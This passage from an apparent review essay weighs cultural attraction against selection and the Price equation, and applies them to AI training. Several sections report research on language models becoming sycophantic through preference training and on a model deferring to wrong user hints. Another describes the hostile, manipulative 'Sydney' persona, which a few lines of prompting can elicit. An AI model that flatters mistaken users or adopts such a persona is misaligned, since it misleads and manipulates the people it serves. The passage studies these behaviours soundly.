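| Threatening | Yes | No |
| Disgusting | No | No |

Only negative content had an advantage in both experiments. Threatening content did better when people had to remember and retell it, but not when they decided whether to share it. Disgusting content had no advantage in either, and people were slightly less willing to share it anonymously. Acerbi suggests that both versions of the outbreak story may have been gripping because both were about infection. The experiments also used only one story for each kind of content, and participants reported what they would share without actually sharing anything.

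The preference may vary between societies. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Emotional Selection on Transmission of Information*, which Coultas co-wrote, reports a bias towards stories about rats and maggots among Americans but not among Indians. It is therefore safest to treat Mesoudi's point as a possibility to check in each case. Evidence that a preference affects what people choose to pass on does not show that it affects how they retell it, or the reverse.

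### A preference for agreeable answers

The same thing may happen with agreement in AI models. If people prefer answers that agree with them, that preference can affect which answers training reinforces, and the trained model might then lean towards agreement when it rewrites other texts.

The first step is selection among a model's possible outputs. Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. Whether they are depends on what people like. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that, in one set of human choices, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which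 answer people preferred.

The preference seems to be weak, however. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three such datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. In that dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The remaining cases were ties. In the other two, the gaps were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

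An automated judge can add a preference of its own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, a language model wrote one set of grading criteria that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. Some of the criteria rewarded agreement, though nobody had asked for that. The supportiveness criteria, for instance, favoured answers that validate the user's views. The researchers then trained copies of a small model, each on one set of criteria, by reinforcing the answers that scored best. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, against 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the result shows that such criteria can favour agreement, not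 that they usually do.

The second step would be biased transformation. Language models alter texts in consistent directions. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models made texts sound more certain, and the effect was larger after five successive rewrites than after one. Changes in tone are less predictable. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models revising essays increased positive sentiment by 37–54%, but also increased negative sentiment by 24–38%. In *CLEAR* (2025), a Llama model that rewrote arguments tended to make their tone more neutral. A positive tone is in any case different from agreeing with a user who is mistaken.

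The link between the two steps is therefore still a conjecture. The models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained would be well suited to testing it because they come in pairs that differ only in the criteria used in training. Researchers could have both models in a pair reword the same neutral prompts. If the model trained to be supportive produced more flattering prompts than the other, a single preference would have caused both selection among a model's answers and, later, a biased transformation of a population of prompts.

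### Explanations that need both

Lewens argues that cultural attraction and selection can be parts of one explanation. He takes his model from evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how the growth of organisms makes some variations more likely to arise than others. Selection can act only on the variations that do arise, so explaining why a species evolved in one direction may require both development and selection. Lewens proposes that factors of attraction likewise make certain cultural variants easy to produce, and selection can then act on those variants.

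He also describes how attraction can produce effects that people usually credit to selection. Selection can help create new things as well as spread existing ones, because it multiplies the starting points for the next improvement. If each owner of a fairly good compass has a one in a thousand chance of inventing a better one, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 1% with ten owners and about 63% with a thousand.

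Lewens's argument does not depend on why the fairly good compass became common. People may have copied its makers more often, or the design may be so clear that anyone who sees it can work out how to build one, in which case it spread through attraction. Lewens admits that better designs will not always spread this way, because they are often harder to understand. Nor does every improvement require many copies of an intermediate design. Thomas Edison received a report on Philipp Reis's telephone in 1875 and soon sketched several alternatives, drawing on his own earlier work. The ideas passed between a few skilled people.

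The company is a simple case where an explanation needs both processes. Suppose that every assistant corrects mistakes at first, that rewording turns 1% of correcting prompts into flattering ones in each round, and that flattering assistants again leave 2.25 times as many successors as correcting ones. After six rounds, about 52% of the assistants flatter. The figure would be about 6% with the rewording alone and zero with the ratings alone.

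There is no obvious way to divide the 52% between the two causes. Neither term of the Price equation shows what would happen if the other process were removed.

### Whether the view could be wrong

The general claim that both processes act, in varying proportions, is very hard to refute. Even a trait that spread entirely through selection or entirely through transformation fits it, because the proportions can be 100% and 0%. The claim rules out only the position that one of the processes never matters, so Acerbi and Mesoudi's complaint about the broad concept of attraction also applies to their own claim.

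Describing the two processes as proportions can also be misleading. Acerbi and Mesoudi place selection and transformation at opposite ends of a continuum from faithful copying to reconstruction. But faithful copying is not itself selection, and first names, their example of a domain where selection matters more, are also Mesoudi's example of random drift. The first simulation represents the relationship better because it has a separate parameter for each process, so s and β can both be high or both be low.

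Evidence could count against Mesoudi's more specific claims. One is that intuitive variants spread mainly through transformation. To test this, researchers need to measure how intuitive a variant is without looking at how it spread, and Mesoudi recommends doing so with transmission chains in several societies. If the chains converged on a variant in only some of the societies where it is common, transformation would be a less likely explanation.

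Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, argues that the traits people already have bias which new ones they acquire. If so, what people find intuitive will change as their culture changes, and the relative weight of attraction and selection within a domain may change too.

Researchers can test this view in a particular population if they can switch selection off. Vallinder and Hughes ran a game in which language-model agents passed advice to their successors, and acknowledged that a bias in how new agents wrote their strategies might explain the changes they saw. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore added a neutral condition, without selection, to their simulated market. If a trait rises as fast in that condition as it does with selection, then selection made no detectable contribution, and the view is wrong for that trait.

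## The view that they are rival explanations

Selectionists and attraction theorists disagree about more than how much selection and biased transformation each contribute. Some selectionists have argued that selection determines where a population ends up even when transformation is much the stronger process. Attraction theorists have argued that traditions persist because of transformation, whereas selectionists usually attribute their persistence to faithful copying.

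### A model in which weak selection wins

In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) replied to Sperber and two other anthropologists, Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer, who argued that people reconstruct ideas instead of replicating them, that ideas rarely come in discrete units, and that strong attractors swamp any effect of selection. Henrich and Boyd accepted the first two claims and the existence of strong attractors for the sake of argument, but tried to show that the third claim does not follow.

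Henrich and Boyd also discuss farming contracts in Illinois. Landowners and the farmers who work their land nearly always split the crop either equally or two to one in the landowner's favor. The contracts hardly vary within a community, although the quality of the land does. Henrich and Boyd suggest that simple ratios could be attractors because people find them easier to grasp and remember than a ratio such as 1.38 to 3.13.

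In the model, each person's idea of a fair contract is a number x, where 0 is an equal split and 1 is a two-to-one split. Each learner does two things at every time step.

1. The learner chooses someone to learn from. The chance of choosing a particular person is proportional to 1 + sx. With s at 0.05, a person at 1 gets 5% more learners than a person at 0, perhaps because people with that contract do better. This is selection.
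2. The learner works out that person's idea but shifts it towards an attractor. If the idea is below a threshold m, it moves part of the way to 0. If it is above m, it moves part of the way to 1. This is biased transformation.

Henrich and Boyd simulated 200 people whose ideas were spread evenly between 0, an equal split, and 1, a two-to-one split. Each learner moved half of the distance from the idea they copied to an attractor, which was 0 for ideas below 0.6 and 1 for ideas above it. Someone who learned from a person at 0.5 would therefore end up at 0.25, and the next learner in line at 0.125. The population ended up at two to one, even though transformation was far stronger than selection and 60% of people began on the side of the equal split.

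This happens because transformation never moves an idea across the threshold. After five steps, every idea is within 0.02 of an attractor, so transformation has almost no further effect. The population is now split into two groups, and the group at 1 grows by about 5% relative to the other at each step. At that rate, it makes up half of the population after about ten steps and 99% after a little over a hundred.

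Henrich and Boyd derive the result from the Price equation:

average w × change in average x = Cov(w, x) + E(w × Δx)

Here w is the relative number of learners a person gets, and Δx is the shift those learners make. The covariance, Cov(w, x), is the selection term, which is positive if people with a higher x get more learners. The other term is the average shift, weighted by the number of learners. Once everyone is at 0 or 1, learners no longer shift, so that term is zero and the equation reduces to the replicator equation, the formula for pure selection.

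They concluded that anyone who believes in several strong attractors should accept models with discrete variants, because these models become more accurate as the attractors get stronger. This follows from the model, but attraction still contributed to the outcome, since it created the two variants and selection then determined which one prevailed.

Even within the model, selection does not always determine the outcome. Henrich and Boyd report that chance is more likely to take the population to 0 if there are few people, if s is very small or if the threshold is high. The threshold's position is a feature of attraction. If it were at 0.95, only about ten of the 200 people would start on the two-to-one side. Their contract would then die out in about 37% of runs despite its advantage, according to a standard approximation from population genetics.

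### What changes if people can cross the threshold

Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, replied that Henrich and Boyd's result depends on treating attraction as deterministic, whereas Sperber's original account was probabilistic. Scott-Phillips and colleagues compare deterministic attractors to black holes, from which nothing escapes. If learners only tend to move towards an attractor, some will move away from it, and a few may reach another. Claidière and Sperber showed how to model attraction probabilistically and argued that attraction and selection then both affect the outcome.

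An extension of the contract example shows why. Suppose everyone is already at one of the two attractors, and people with the two-to-one contract still get 5% more learners, but some learners now switch contracts. An equal split is easier to think of, so switches towards it are five times as common as switches away from it.

| Learners who switch to an equal split | Learners who switch to two to one | Final share with two to one |
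|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 80% |
| 10% | 2% | 23% |

Without selection, the final share would be 17% at either non-zero rate of switching. Selection therefore adds 63 percentage points when switching is rare and only 6 when it is common. Henrich and Boyd's result holds if nobody switches, and nearly holds if switching is very rare compared with the advantage in selection. Researchers have to measure how often people switch.

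A different model in Henrich and Boyd's own paper also gives transformation a say in the outcome. All N learners try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Their typical attempt falls short by an amount α, but the attempts vary, with a spread of β, and a few surpass the original. The average skill then changes at each step by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

This is positive only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If the typical loss is three times the spread, 12 learners are enough for the skill to improve, but if it is seven times the spread, more than 600 are needed. Henrich and Boyd meant this as a defence of selection, because a large enough group can make up for poor copying. But they accept that there may be no cumulative improvement in domains such as some religious beliefs, where people distort ideas heavily and in much the same way.

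Morin says the schools clearly disagree about whether selective imitation always trumps transformation. They can disagree about this because both papers use "attraction" in the narrow sense. According to Scott-Phillips and colleagues, Claidière and Sperber deliberately adopted that usage to engage with Henrich and Boyd's model. Claidière and Sperber have the better argument on the general claim, because a result that holds only if nobody ever escapes an attractor cannot show that selection always trumps transformation.

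### What keeps a tradition the same

The attraction theorists' deeper objection is about stability. In biology, the machinery that copies DNA keeps genes the same from one generation to the next, while the environment largely determines which genes spread. Scott-Phillips and colleagues point out that selectionist models usually make a similar division in culture, with faithful copying keeping a population stable and various forces, including selection, changing it. Selectionists often present this division as a simplification, but it has led many researchers to look for psychological mechanisms that copy accurately enough to sustain a tradition.

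Attraction theorists hold that the same processes produce both stability and change in culture. *Culture without copying or selection* gives the example of English words borrowed into Hawaiian. Speakers replace *b* and *f* with *p*, and they turn *t*, *d*, *s*, *z* and several other sounds into *k*. Once a word contains only Hawaiian sounds, the same habits of speech leave it unchanged. An observer who first heard the word at that point might credit its stability to careful copying, just as someone who first saw Morin's photocopier after the page had turned black might think it was working properly.

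Morin argues against what he calls the Imitation Hypothesis, the view that traditions last chiefly because people copy and remember them faithfully. He claims that a general talent for faithful copying is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tradition to last. A tradition can survive even if most attempts to pass it on fail or distort it badly. People also meet the same tradition many times and from several sources, which gives them chances to correct their errors. And if a form is intuitive, they can rebuild it from a poor version.

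Henrich and Boyd agree that individuals need not copy accurately, but they attribute stability to conformity. Suppose there are two variants and learners mistake one for the other 20% of the time. If each learner observes one person, a variant that 80% of people hold falls to 68%, 61% and 56% over three rounds of learning. If each learner observes ten people and adopts whichever variant seems more common, the errors mostly cancel out. In a population where everyone holds the same variant, only about 2% of these learners acquire the wrong one.

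Evidence can help decide between these two accounts of stability because they lead to different predictions. Conformity can preserve either variant once it is common, so two communities can remain different even in the same environment. Shared reconstruction preserves only the forms that suit their learners, so communities of similar learners should become more alike.

### Can a population be stable without copying or selection?

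In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues used simulations to test whether transformation alone can produce stability. Each cultural item was a point in a square, whose two dimensions could represent features such as the size and width of an arrowhead. At every step, 100 new items replaced 100 old ones. Selection or transformation favoured the form at the centre of the square.

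They compared several ways of producing new items. In one, each new item had a randomly chosen parent and differed from it by a copying error in a random direction. In the selection version, the errors were also random, but the parent was whichever of two randomly chosen items lay closer to the centre. In the transformation version, the parent was chosen at random, but the new item tended to differ from it in the direction of the centre, and the change tended to be larger when the parent was further away.

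With random parents and random errors, the population was stable from one step to the next but wandered over thousands of steps, even when the errors were tiny. Selection stopped the wandering, and so did biased transformation, which gathered the items at the centre and kept them there without selection or accurate copying. Accurate copying was therefore not necessary for lasting stability, and on its own it was enough only if it was perfect.

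The simulation shows that a tradition can last without faithful copying, but not how common such traditions are. It assumes that everyone transforms items towards the same point, and that assumption would need evidence in any real case.

A further simulation combined random copying errors with biased transformation. Surprisingly, smaller copying errors made biased transformation more common, because items that had reached the centre stayed close to it, and the model assumed that items close to the centre were more likely to undergo biased transformation. The result might not hold where people transform unusual items more often than typical ones, but it shows that faithful copying and biased transformation can support each other.

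The simulations also produced two signatures that might help to tell the processes apart. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues found them by starting all the items near one corner of the square and following them to the centre.

| | Copying with selection | Biased transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between an item and its parent | Small throughout | Large at first, then small |
| Path of the population | A gradual climb | A rapid jump, then stability |
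| Effect of a larger population | Reaches stability sooner | None |

The paths differ because the changes differ in size. Copying errors had a fixed range, so the population could only move in small steps. Under biased transformation, the population covered about 60% of the remaining distance in a typical step. Experiments with invented languages show the same pattern. Early learners change the language a lot, and later learners, who receive a more structured version, reproduce it more closely. The effect of population size agrees with Mesoudi's simulations.

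Large early changes followed by stability are better evidence for telling the two explanations apart than a gradual climb is. Selection with large copying errors would not produce this pattern, because the errors would keep scattering the population. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues note that biased transformation would also look gradual if the changes were smaller. A gradual change therefore leaves both explanations open unless there is independent evidence about how people alter what they copy.

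### Portraits, bloodletting and violins

The two schools have disagreed about several real traditions, and the quality of the evidence varies between them.

Morin credits the trend towards direct gaze in portraits to a preference that even babies show. Scott-Phillips and colleagues treat this preference as a source of biased transformation, but Mesoudi answers that novices could have preferred to copy portraits that already had a direct gaze, or the painters who made them.

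Morin's data cannot separate these possibilities, but he does have evidence against one form of selection. Younger Renaissance painters produced more direct-gaze portraits than their elders, despite the prestige of famous older painters, so novices were evidently not just copying the most prestigious masters. They may still have copied whichever portraits caught their attention. Scott-Phillips and colleagues report the trend both in what individual painters chose to paint and in which portraits became popular, and the trend in popularity suggests selection. Records of who taught whom could help show whether many painters abandoned the averted gaze their teachers had used, which would be transformation, or whether painters of direct gazes simply had more pupils, which would be selection.

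Experiments on bloodletting provide evidence of transformation. Mesoudi describes a series in which Miton, Claidière and Mercier tried to explain why the practice appeared independently in many societies. Participants passed stories from person to person in chains. Stories about bloodletting were more memorable and lasted longer than equivalent stories about other treatments, and stories about accidental cuts sometimes turned into stories about bloodletting. The researchers credited biased transformation, and Mesoudi largely agrees. He adds that bloodletting does not work, so people are unlikely to have spread it by copying the treatments with the best results.

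The finding about accidental cuts supports transformation better than the finding that stories about bloodletting last longer than others, which one could call selection among stories. Bloodletting appeared in stories about accidental cuts that had not contained it, so there was nothing to select. But chains of this kind cannot detect selection by choice, so the experiments show only that people can reinvent bloodletting, not how much of its history consists of reinvention. People may also have chosen to repeat the idea because it appealed to them, or because a respected healer recommended it.

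Mesoudi's main example of selection is the sound holes of violins. He describes a study in which Nia and colleagues traced the holes from simple circles in the 10th century to the f-shape of the 18th, which makes the instrument much more powerful. They found that the changes in shape were small enough to be accidents of craftsmanship. Makers then copied the violins that happened to sound better. Two 19th-century makers, Savart and Chanot, tried to design better violins from scientific principles, but Savart's trapezoidal violin and Chanot's guitar-shaped one both sounded worse than the standard design.

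An attraction theorist could answer that weak biased transformation would also produce gradual change. Even if accidents could account for the changes, makers may sometimes have nudged a hole towards a shape they thought sounded better. Savart and Chanot failed with large deliberate changes, but smaller ones could still have worked. Selection is nevertheless the more plausible explanation, because makers would have needed to know which way to nudge a hole, and the effect of its shape on sound is hard to understand. Attraction theorists have little reason to resist this conclusion. Morin accepts that faithful copying sometimes leads to cultural evolution that resembles natural selection, and suggests that the schools may differ partly because one studies technology and institutions while the other studies religion and oral traditions.

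### The Sydney persona

A similar dispute could arise over a trait of AI systems. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a persona that called itself Sydney and was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and at times hostile or manipulative. Users posted their conversations with it on social media, and journalists wrote about them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper about how people might slowly lose influence to AI, reports that models from other companies easily fall into similar behaviour. A few lines of prompting are enough for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. To prevent this, companies now usually modify the models they offer to customers.

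One explanation is that later models that behave like Sydney are imitating a character that appears often in their training data. Users shared the strange conversations much more than ordinary ones, so accounts of Sydney became common in that data. This is mainly selection among posts, and it happened before any later model learned from them.

The other explanation is that models reconstruct Sydney easily. Given a hint of a chatbot that feels threatened, a model may fill in the rest of the character whether or not it has read about Sydney, perhaps because fiction contains many such machines. This would be biased transformation, since different starting points would lead to the same persona. Kulveit and colleagues mention both the viral posts and how easily machines can represent and reproduce the pattern. They discuss both as a change in cultural selection, but a model's tendency to complete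 a character in a certain way is a factor of attraction.

The recurrence of Sydney in Llama fits either explanation. Different companies built the two systems, but both draw on public text, so Llama could have learned about Sydney from the internet. In Mesoudi's simulations, separate groups came to share a trait through occasional contact, and shared training text is a form of contact. Sydney's first appearance is slightly better evidence for reconstruction, because there were no viral posts about the persona to learn from yet. But it involved only one system, so it does not show that other models would produce the same character unaided.

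Researchers could test the explanations with two models that differ only in whether their training text mentions Sydney. They would give both models the same few lines of prompting, without the name, and have judges rate how closely the replies resemble the original persona. If both models resembled it equally often, reconstruction would be enough to explain the recurrence. If only the model trained on text about Sydney resembled it, the posts about Sydney would be essential. The result might well fall between these two outcomes.

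An intermediate result would be hard to interpret, because reposting can also strengthen the tendency to reconstruct. Morin makes a related point about medieval scribes, who probably became more familiar with a word each time they copied it, and so more likely to "correct" other spellings to match. Similarly, a model trained on many accounts of Sydney may produce the character from fewer hints. Users' selection of posts would then be one cause of a later bias in transformation.

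### Rival theories and rival accounts of one change

The question about Sydney can be answered without settling whether either school is right about culture in general. In *Cultural Attraction Theory*, Heintz (2018) describes the theory as holding that cultural phenomena result from psychological or ecological factors of attraction. If those factors include every cause that makes one type more common than another, selection is one of them and not a rival. If the theory means that biased transformation is always the main cause, violins are a serious counterexample. Henrich and Boyd's result is not a universal rule either, because it fails when there is even a small amount of switching between attractors.

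The question may have no correct general answer. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, argues that cultural cases differ greatly in how closely they resemble genetic evolution, and calls this a serious blow to the hope of a unified Darwinian theory of culture. Scott-Phillips and colleagues likewise deny that one theory can cover all cultural transmission, and compare the study of culture to medical epidemiology, which has no general theory either. Their comparison counts equally against treating attraction or selection as a universal explanation.

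Some of the remaining disagreement is about aims and methods. According to Scott-Phillips and colleagues, many selectionists want to know how culture helps people adapt to their environments, while attraction theorists want to know why cultural items take the forms they do. Direct gaze in portraits, for example, matters a great deal to the second project but hardly at all to the first. The schools also disagree about whether researchers can study how traits spread without examining the psychology of learning. Attraction theorists think leaving it out is a mistake if the same psychology produces both stability and change. The answer will depend on which approach turns out to explain more, which no single tradition can settle.

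The two explanations can compete more straightforwardly over a single change. Morin and Mesoudi agree that researchers have to estimate the balance between attraction and selection case by case, and two estimates for the same case can conflict. If one historian says that most painters of direct gazes had learned the style from their teachers, and another says that most had learned to paint averted gazes and then changed, at most one of them is right.

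## How the split depends on what is counted as the population

To estimate how much selection and biased transformation each contributed to a change, researchers usually use the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. Its selection and transmission terms always add up to the whole change. But researchers must first decide what counts as a member of the population and how long a step lasts, and these decisions can move an entire change from one term to the other.

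### Deriving the equation

Suppose each member of a population has a number z for its trait. In the invented company, z can be 1 for an assistant that flatters and 0 for one that corrects, so that the average of z is the share of flatterers. The derivation needs three more quantities for each member:

- q, its share of the present population
- w, its relative success, which is the number of descendants it leaves divided by the average number
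- Δz, the difference between its descendants' average trait and its own

A member's descendants make up a share qw of the next population, and their average trait is z + Δz. Adding up all the members gives the new average, and subtracting the old average gives the change:

change in average z = Σ qw(z + Δz) − Σ qz = Σ q(w − 1)z + Σ qwΔz

Because w averages 1, the sum of q(w − 1)z is the covariance of w and z. The sum of qwΔz is the average of wΔz. The equation therefore becomes:

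change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

This is the equation Henrich and Boyd used, with average success set to 1. The covariance, or selection term, is the change that would occur if every descendant had exactly its ancestor's trait. The transmission term, E(wΔz), is the average difference between descendants and their ancestors, weighted by how many descendants each ancestor left.

In each of the company's two histories, only one term is nonzero. In the first step of the selection history, flattering assistants have a relative success of 2, so the selection term is 0.1 × (2 − 1), or 10 percentage points. The copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero. In the transformation history, every assistant has one successor, so the selection term is zero. Of the 90% of assistants that correct mistakes, a ninth have flattering successors, so the transmission term is 10 percentage points.

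### Opposing terms in a population at rest

The equation can also show opposing changes in a population whose frequencies stay constant. For example, the imaginary community settled at 13.7% "dar-ta" and 86.3% "day-ta", but in the matrix that Claidière and colleagues built for it, each "dar-ta" leads to nine utterances at the next step and each "day-ta" to only 5.1.

If we treat these utterances as descendants, the 13.7% who say "dar-ta" are the source of 21.8% of the next generation, so selection favours "dar-ta" by about 8.2 percentage points at every step. But four in nine of its descendants are "day-ta", which lowers its share by 9.7 points, and descendants of "day-ta" that switch to "dar-ta" add back only 1.5 points. The transmission term is therefore −8.2 points. The total change is zero, and "dar-ta" stays rare despite its higher relative success.

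*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) simulates a similar conflict among singers. Singers with complex songs attract more learners, so selection favours complexity. But the learners forget some of the surprising notes and fill the gaps with obvious ones. Songs become simpler over 20 generations because learning removes more complexity than selection adds.

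### A trait that hitchhikes on correct answers

Soubki and colleagues applied the equation to reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a language model's answers and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Their population consists of prompt-and-answer pairs, and they derived the equation as above, with probabilities in place of numbers of descendants. A pair's relative success is its probability after the update divided by its probability before. The trait is any property one can score, such as whether the answer agrees with the user.

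In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion parameters, to answer arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6 by choosing one of four options. In five versions of the training, each prompt included a hint, in which the user guessed at the answer or passed on someone else's suggestion. The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. A sixth version had no hints. The researchers ran each version three times, for 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question. Only correct answers earned a reward, whether or not they matched the hint.

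To measure sycophancy, the researchers showed the model 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. They counted how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint was for that option, and subtracted how often it chose the same option when the hint was for another. The result is 0 if hints have no effect and 1 if the model always copies them.

Models trained on hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Models trained with no hints, or with hints that were correct 10% or 25% of the time, ended up following almost none. The threshold probably falls between 25% and 50% because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, and a model that is poor at arithmetic gains from copying hints that are right more often than that.

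For the Price estimate, the researchers sampled answers from the model before each update and calculated the ratio of each answer's probability after the update to its probability before. They took the covariance between these ratios and whether the answer matched the wrong hint, subtracted the same covariance for the other hint, and summed the differences over all the updates. The estimate, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.033 of the change they measured directly on fresh answers.

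This agreement is not very surprising, because the equation is an identity. Any gap between the estimate and the true change must come from sampling or measurement error. In a simulation with only 8,192 possible pairs, where Soubki and colleagues could calculate every probability, the match was exact. They describe the method as a form of accounting. It can't forecast a change because it requires the updated model.

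Rewarding correctness alone produced almost complete deference to wrong hints. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking", where training amplifies or suppresses a trait that the reward does not explicitly target. They compare it to a Soviet experiment in which breeders selected foxes only for tameness and also got floppy ears and spotted coats.

The comparison fits the simulation better than the arithmetic task. In the simulation, the trait did not affect the reward, but it was more common among good answers and spread with them. In the arithmetic task, copying a hint earned the reward whenever the hint was right. Both cases meet the definition and produce a positive covariance, so the selection term alone can't show whether a trait earns the reward or only accompanies something that does.

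### Why the transmission term was zero

Training cannot change whether a given answer to a given prompt agrees with the hint. It changes only how probable the answer is. Δz is therefore zero for every member of this population, which makes the transmission term zero, as Soubki and colleagues say. The experiment could not have found biased transformation in the model's answers, whatever happened inside the model.

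Selection, unlike transformation, needs existing variants. This matters less if the population is a language model's possible answers, because the model gives almost all of them some probability, however small. The population then already includes forms of flattery that no user has ever seen. If training makes one of them common, this counts as selection under the equation, although a user might reasonably say that the model had learned something new.

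The transmission term can be nonzero for traits inside a model. Soubki and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, on mathematical word problems and tracked 15 features, which are patterns in its internal activity. An answer's trait was how strongly it activated a feature when the researchers ran it through the model.

In one set of runs, they trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features. A given answer then activated each feature to the same degree throughout training, so the transmission term was again zero. In another set, they trained every layer, so the activations could change.

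The relative size of the transmission term varied by feature. For the five features most strongly associated with correct answers at the start, its average size was 55% of the average size of the total change. For the five most strongly associated with wrong answers, it was 2%.

For one feature, the two terms had opposite signs. Over the first three updates, selection raised its average activation by about 0.10, because the answers that activated it became more probable. But the same answers now activated it less, which lowered the average by about 0.15, so the feature weakened overall. The original estimates for these updates were imprecise because they depended heavily on a few answers, but a check with 512 fresh answers from each version of the model gave the same signs in all three runs.

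The transmission term is harder to interpret here. Training may have weakened the concept that the feature represents, or the model may now represent that concept with a different pattern of activity, which the original measure only partly detects. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest rechecking such measures as training proceeds.

### One training step, counted in two ways

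Suppose a training step raises the probability that a model flatters a mistaken user from 30% to 40%. The population could be the model's possible answers, as Soubki and colleagues treated it, or the successive versions of the model.

| Members of the population | Relative success | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 1.33 for flattering answers, 0.86 for correcting ones | +10 points | 0 |
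| Versions of the model | 1 for the only parent | 0 | +10 points |

If the population consists of answers, each answer keeps its trait and the flattering ones become more common, so the change is all selection. If it consists of versions of the model, there is one parent, with a trait value of 30%, and one child, with a value of 40%. Selection is measured by a covariance across parents, which is zero when there is only one parent, so the change is all transmission.

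Both calculations are correct. The same update can favour flattering answers over correcting ones and make the new version of the model more flattering than the old one. The claim that training selected for flattery is therefore compatible with the claim that training transformed the model, provided the first is about answers and the second is about models.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes a similar point about learning algorithms in general. The same mathematical form can describe an update as a change in the average of a population of parameter settings or as a movement of a single setting. Calling a learning algorithm a selection process is therefore partly a choice of description.

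The split also depends on the length of a step. Suppose all 100 of the company's assistants correct mistakes. In the first round, each leaves one successor, but rewording turns ten of the successors into flatterers. In the second round, the company copies prompts exactly, and each flatterer leaves, on average, 2.25 times as many successors as each of the other assistants. The share of flatterers rises from zero to 10% and then to 20%.

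If each round is one step, transmission contributes 10 points and selection another 10. If both rounds together are one step, all the ancestors are assistants that correct mistakes. They do not differ in the trait, so there is no covariance, and all 20 points fall into the transmission term. Selection still happens in the second round, but the longer step counts it as transmission, because the company's preference for flatterers appears only as a difference between the original assistants and their descendants.

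Beheim and Baldini (2012), in *Evolutionary Decomposition and the Mechanisms of Cultural Change*, describe a different problem with long steps. If the smaller animals in a population often die in winter, and breeding happens in summer, an annual census would show that large animals have more offspring. This would be true even if size does not affect breeding, because many of the small animals died before they could breed. Selection by survival would appear in the records as selection by fertility.

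### Two splits of the same step

The split can still vary after the population and the step are agreed. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives the Price equation from the rule for a change in a product, which helps explain why. Suppose a shop sells 10 loaves at $2 each one day and 12 at $3 each the next. Its takings rise by $16. Valuing the two extra loaves at the old price attributes $4 of the rise to the extra sales and $12 to the higher price. Valuing them at the new price gives $6 and $10. The $2 difference arises because sales and price both changed, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

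The split also depends on which form of the Price equation is used. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a form in which the covariance is between relative success and the descendants' trait, and the transmission term is a plain average that gives no extra weight to successful ancestors. For the "data" community at rest, this form gives "dar-ta" a selection advantage of 4.4 points instead of 8.2, and transmission again cancels this advantage exactly. The 3.8-point difference arises because the pronunciation with more descendants also has descendants that convert more often.

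Economists have a similar problem when they divide the wage gap between two groups into differences in characteristics such as education and differences in how well each group's education pays. Frank notes that economists have discussed for decades which group should be the reference for this calculation, and argues that what they learned applies to all such splits.

### The terms are not causes

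The equation holds for any population in which one can trace descent and measure the trait, whatever made the trait change, so its terms do not identify causes by themselves. According to Frank, the equation supports causal claims only with an added assumption about what would have stayed the same if one thing had been different. *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of research on selection at several levels, likewise concludes that calculating separate components does not establish that separate processes produced them.

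The "data" matrix gives an example of such an assumption. Price's equation counts nine descendants for "dar-ta", including the four that become "day-ta". Reading the selection term as the effect of selection requires assuming that these four would have been "dar-ta" if they had not converted. Without conversion, however, they might not have existed at all, for example because those speakers use the word only when they can pronounce it comfortably. If the four are left out, each pronunciation has five descendants of its own type, and selection favours neither. Claidière and colleagues' measure of selection, an item's impact on its own type, gives this second result. The matrix does not show which assumption is right.

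Mesoudi, crediting F. J. Weissing, cautions that the transmission term can strictly be equated with transformation only if selection is very weak and does not depend on how common each variant is. Otherwise, the term also includes other influences, such as a change in the environment.

The clearest case is when the trait is success itself. Suppose the company tracks its assistants' ratings and copies each assistant's prompt in proportion to its rating. The selection term can then never be negative, because assistants with higher ratings always leave more successors. But if users tire of flattery as it becomes more common, the average rating can fall even though every prompt is an exact copy. The Price equation has only two terms, so that fall has to appear in the transmission term. Mesoudi expects selection in culture to be fairly strong and often to depend on how common a variant is, which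 is partly why he relied on his simulations and not on the Price equation.

### Who descends from whom?

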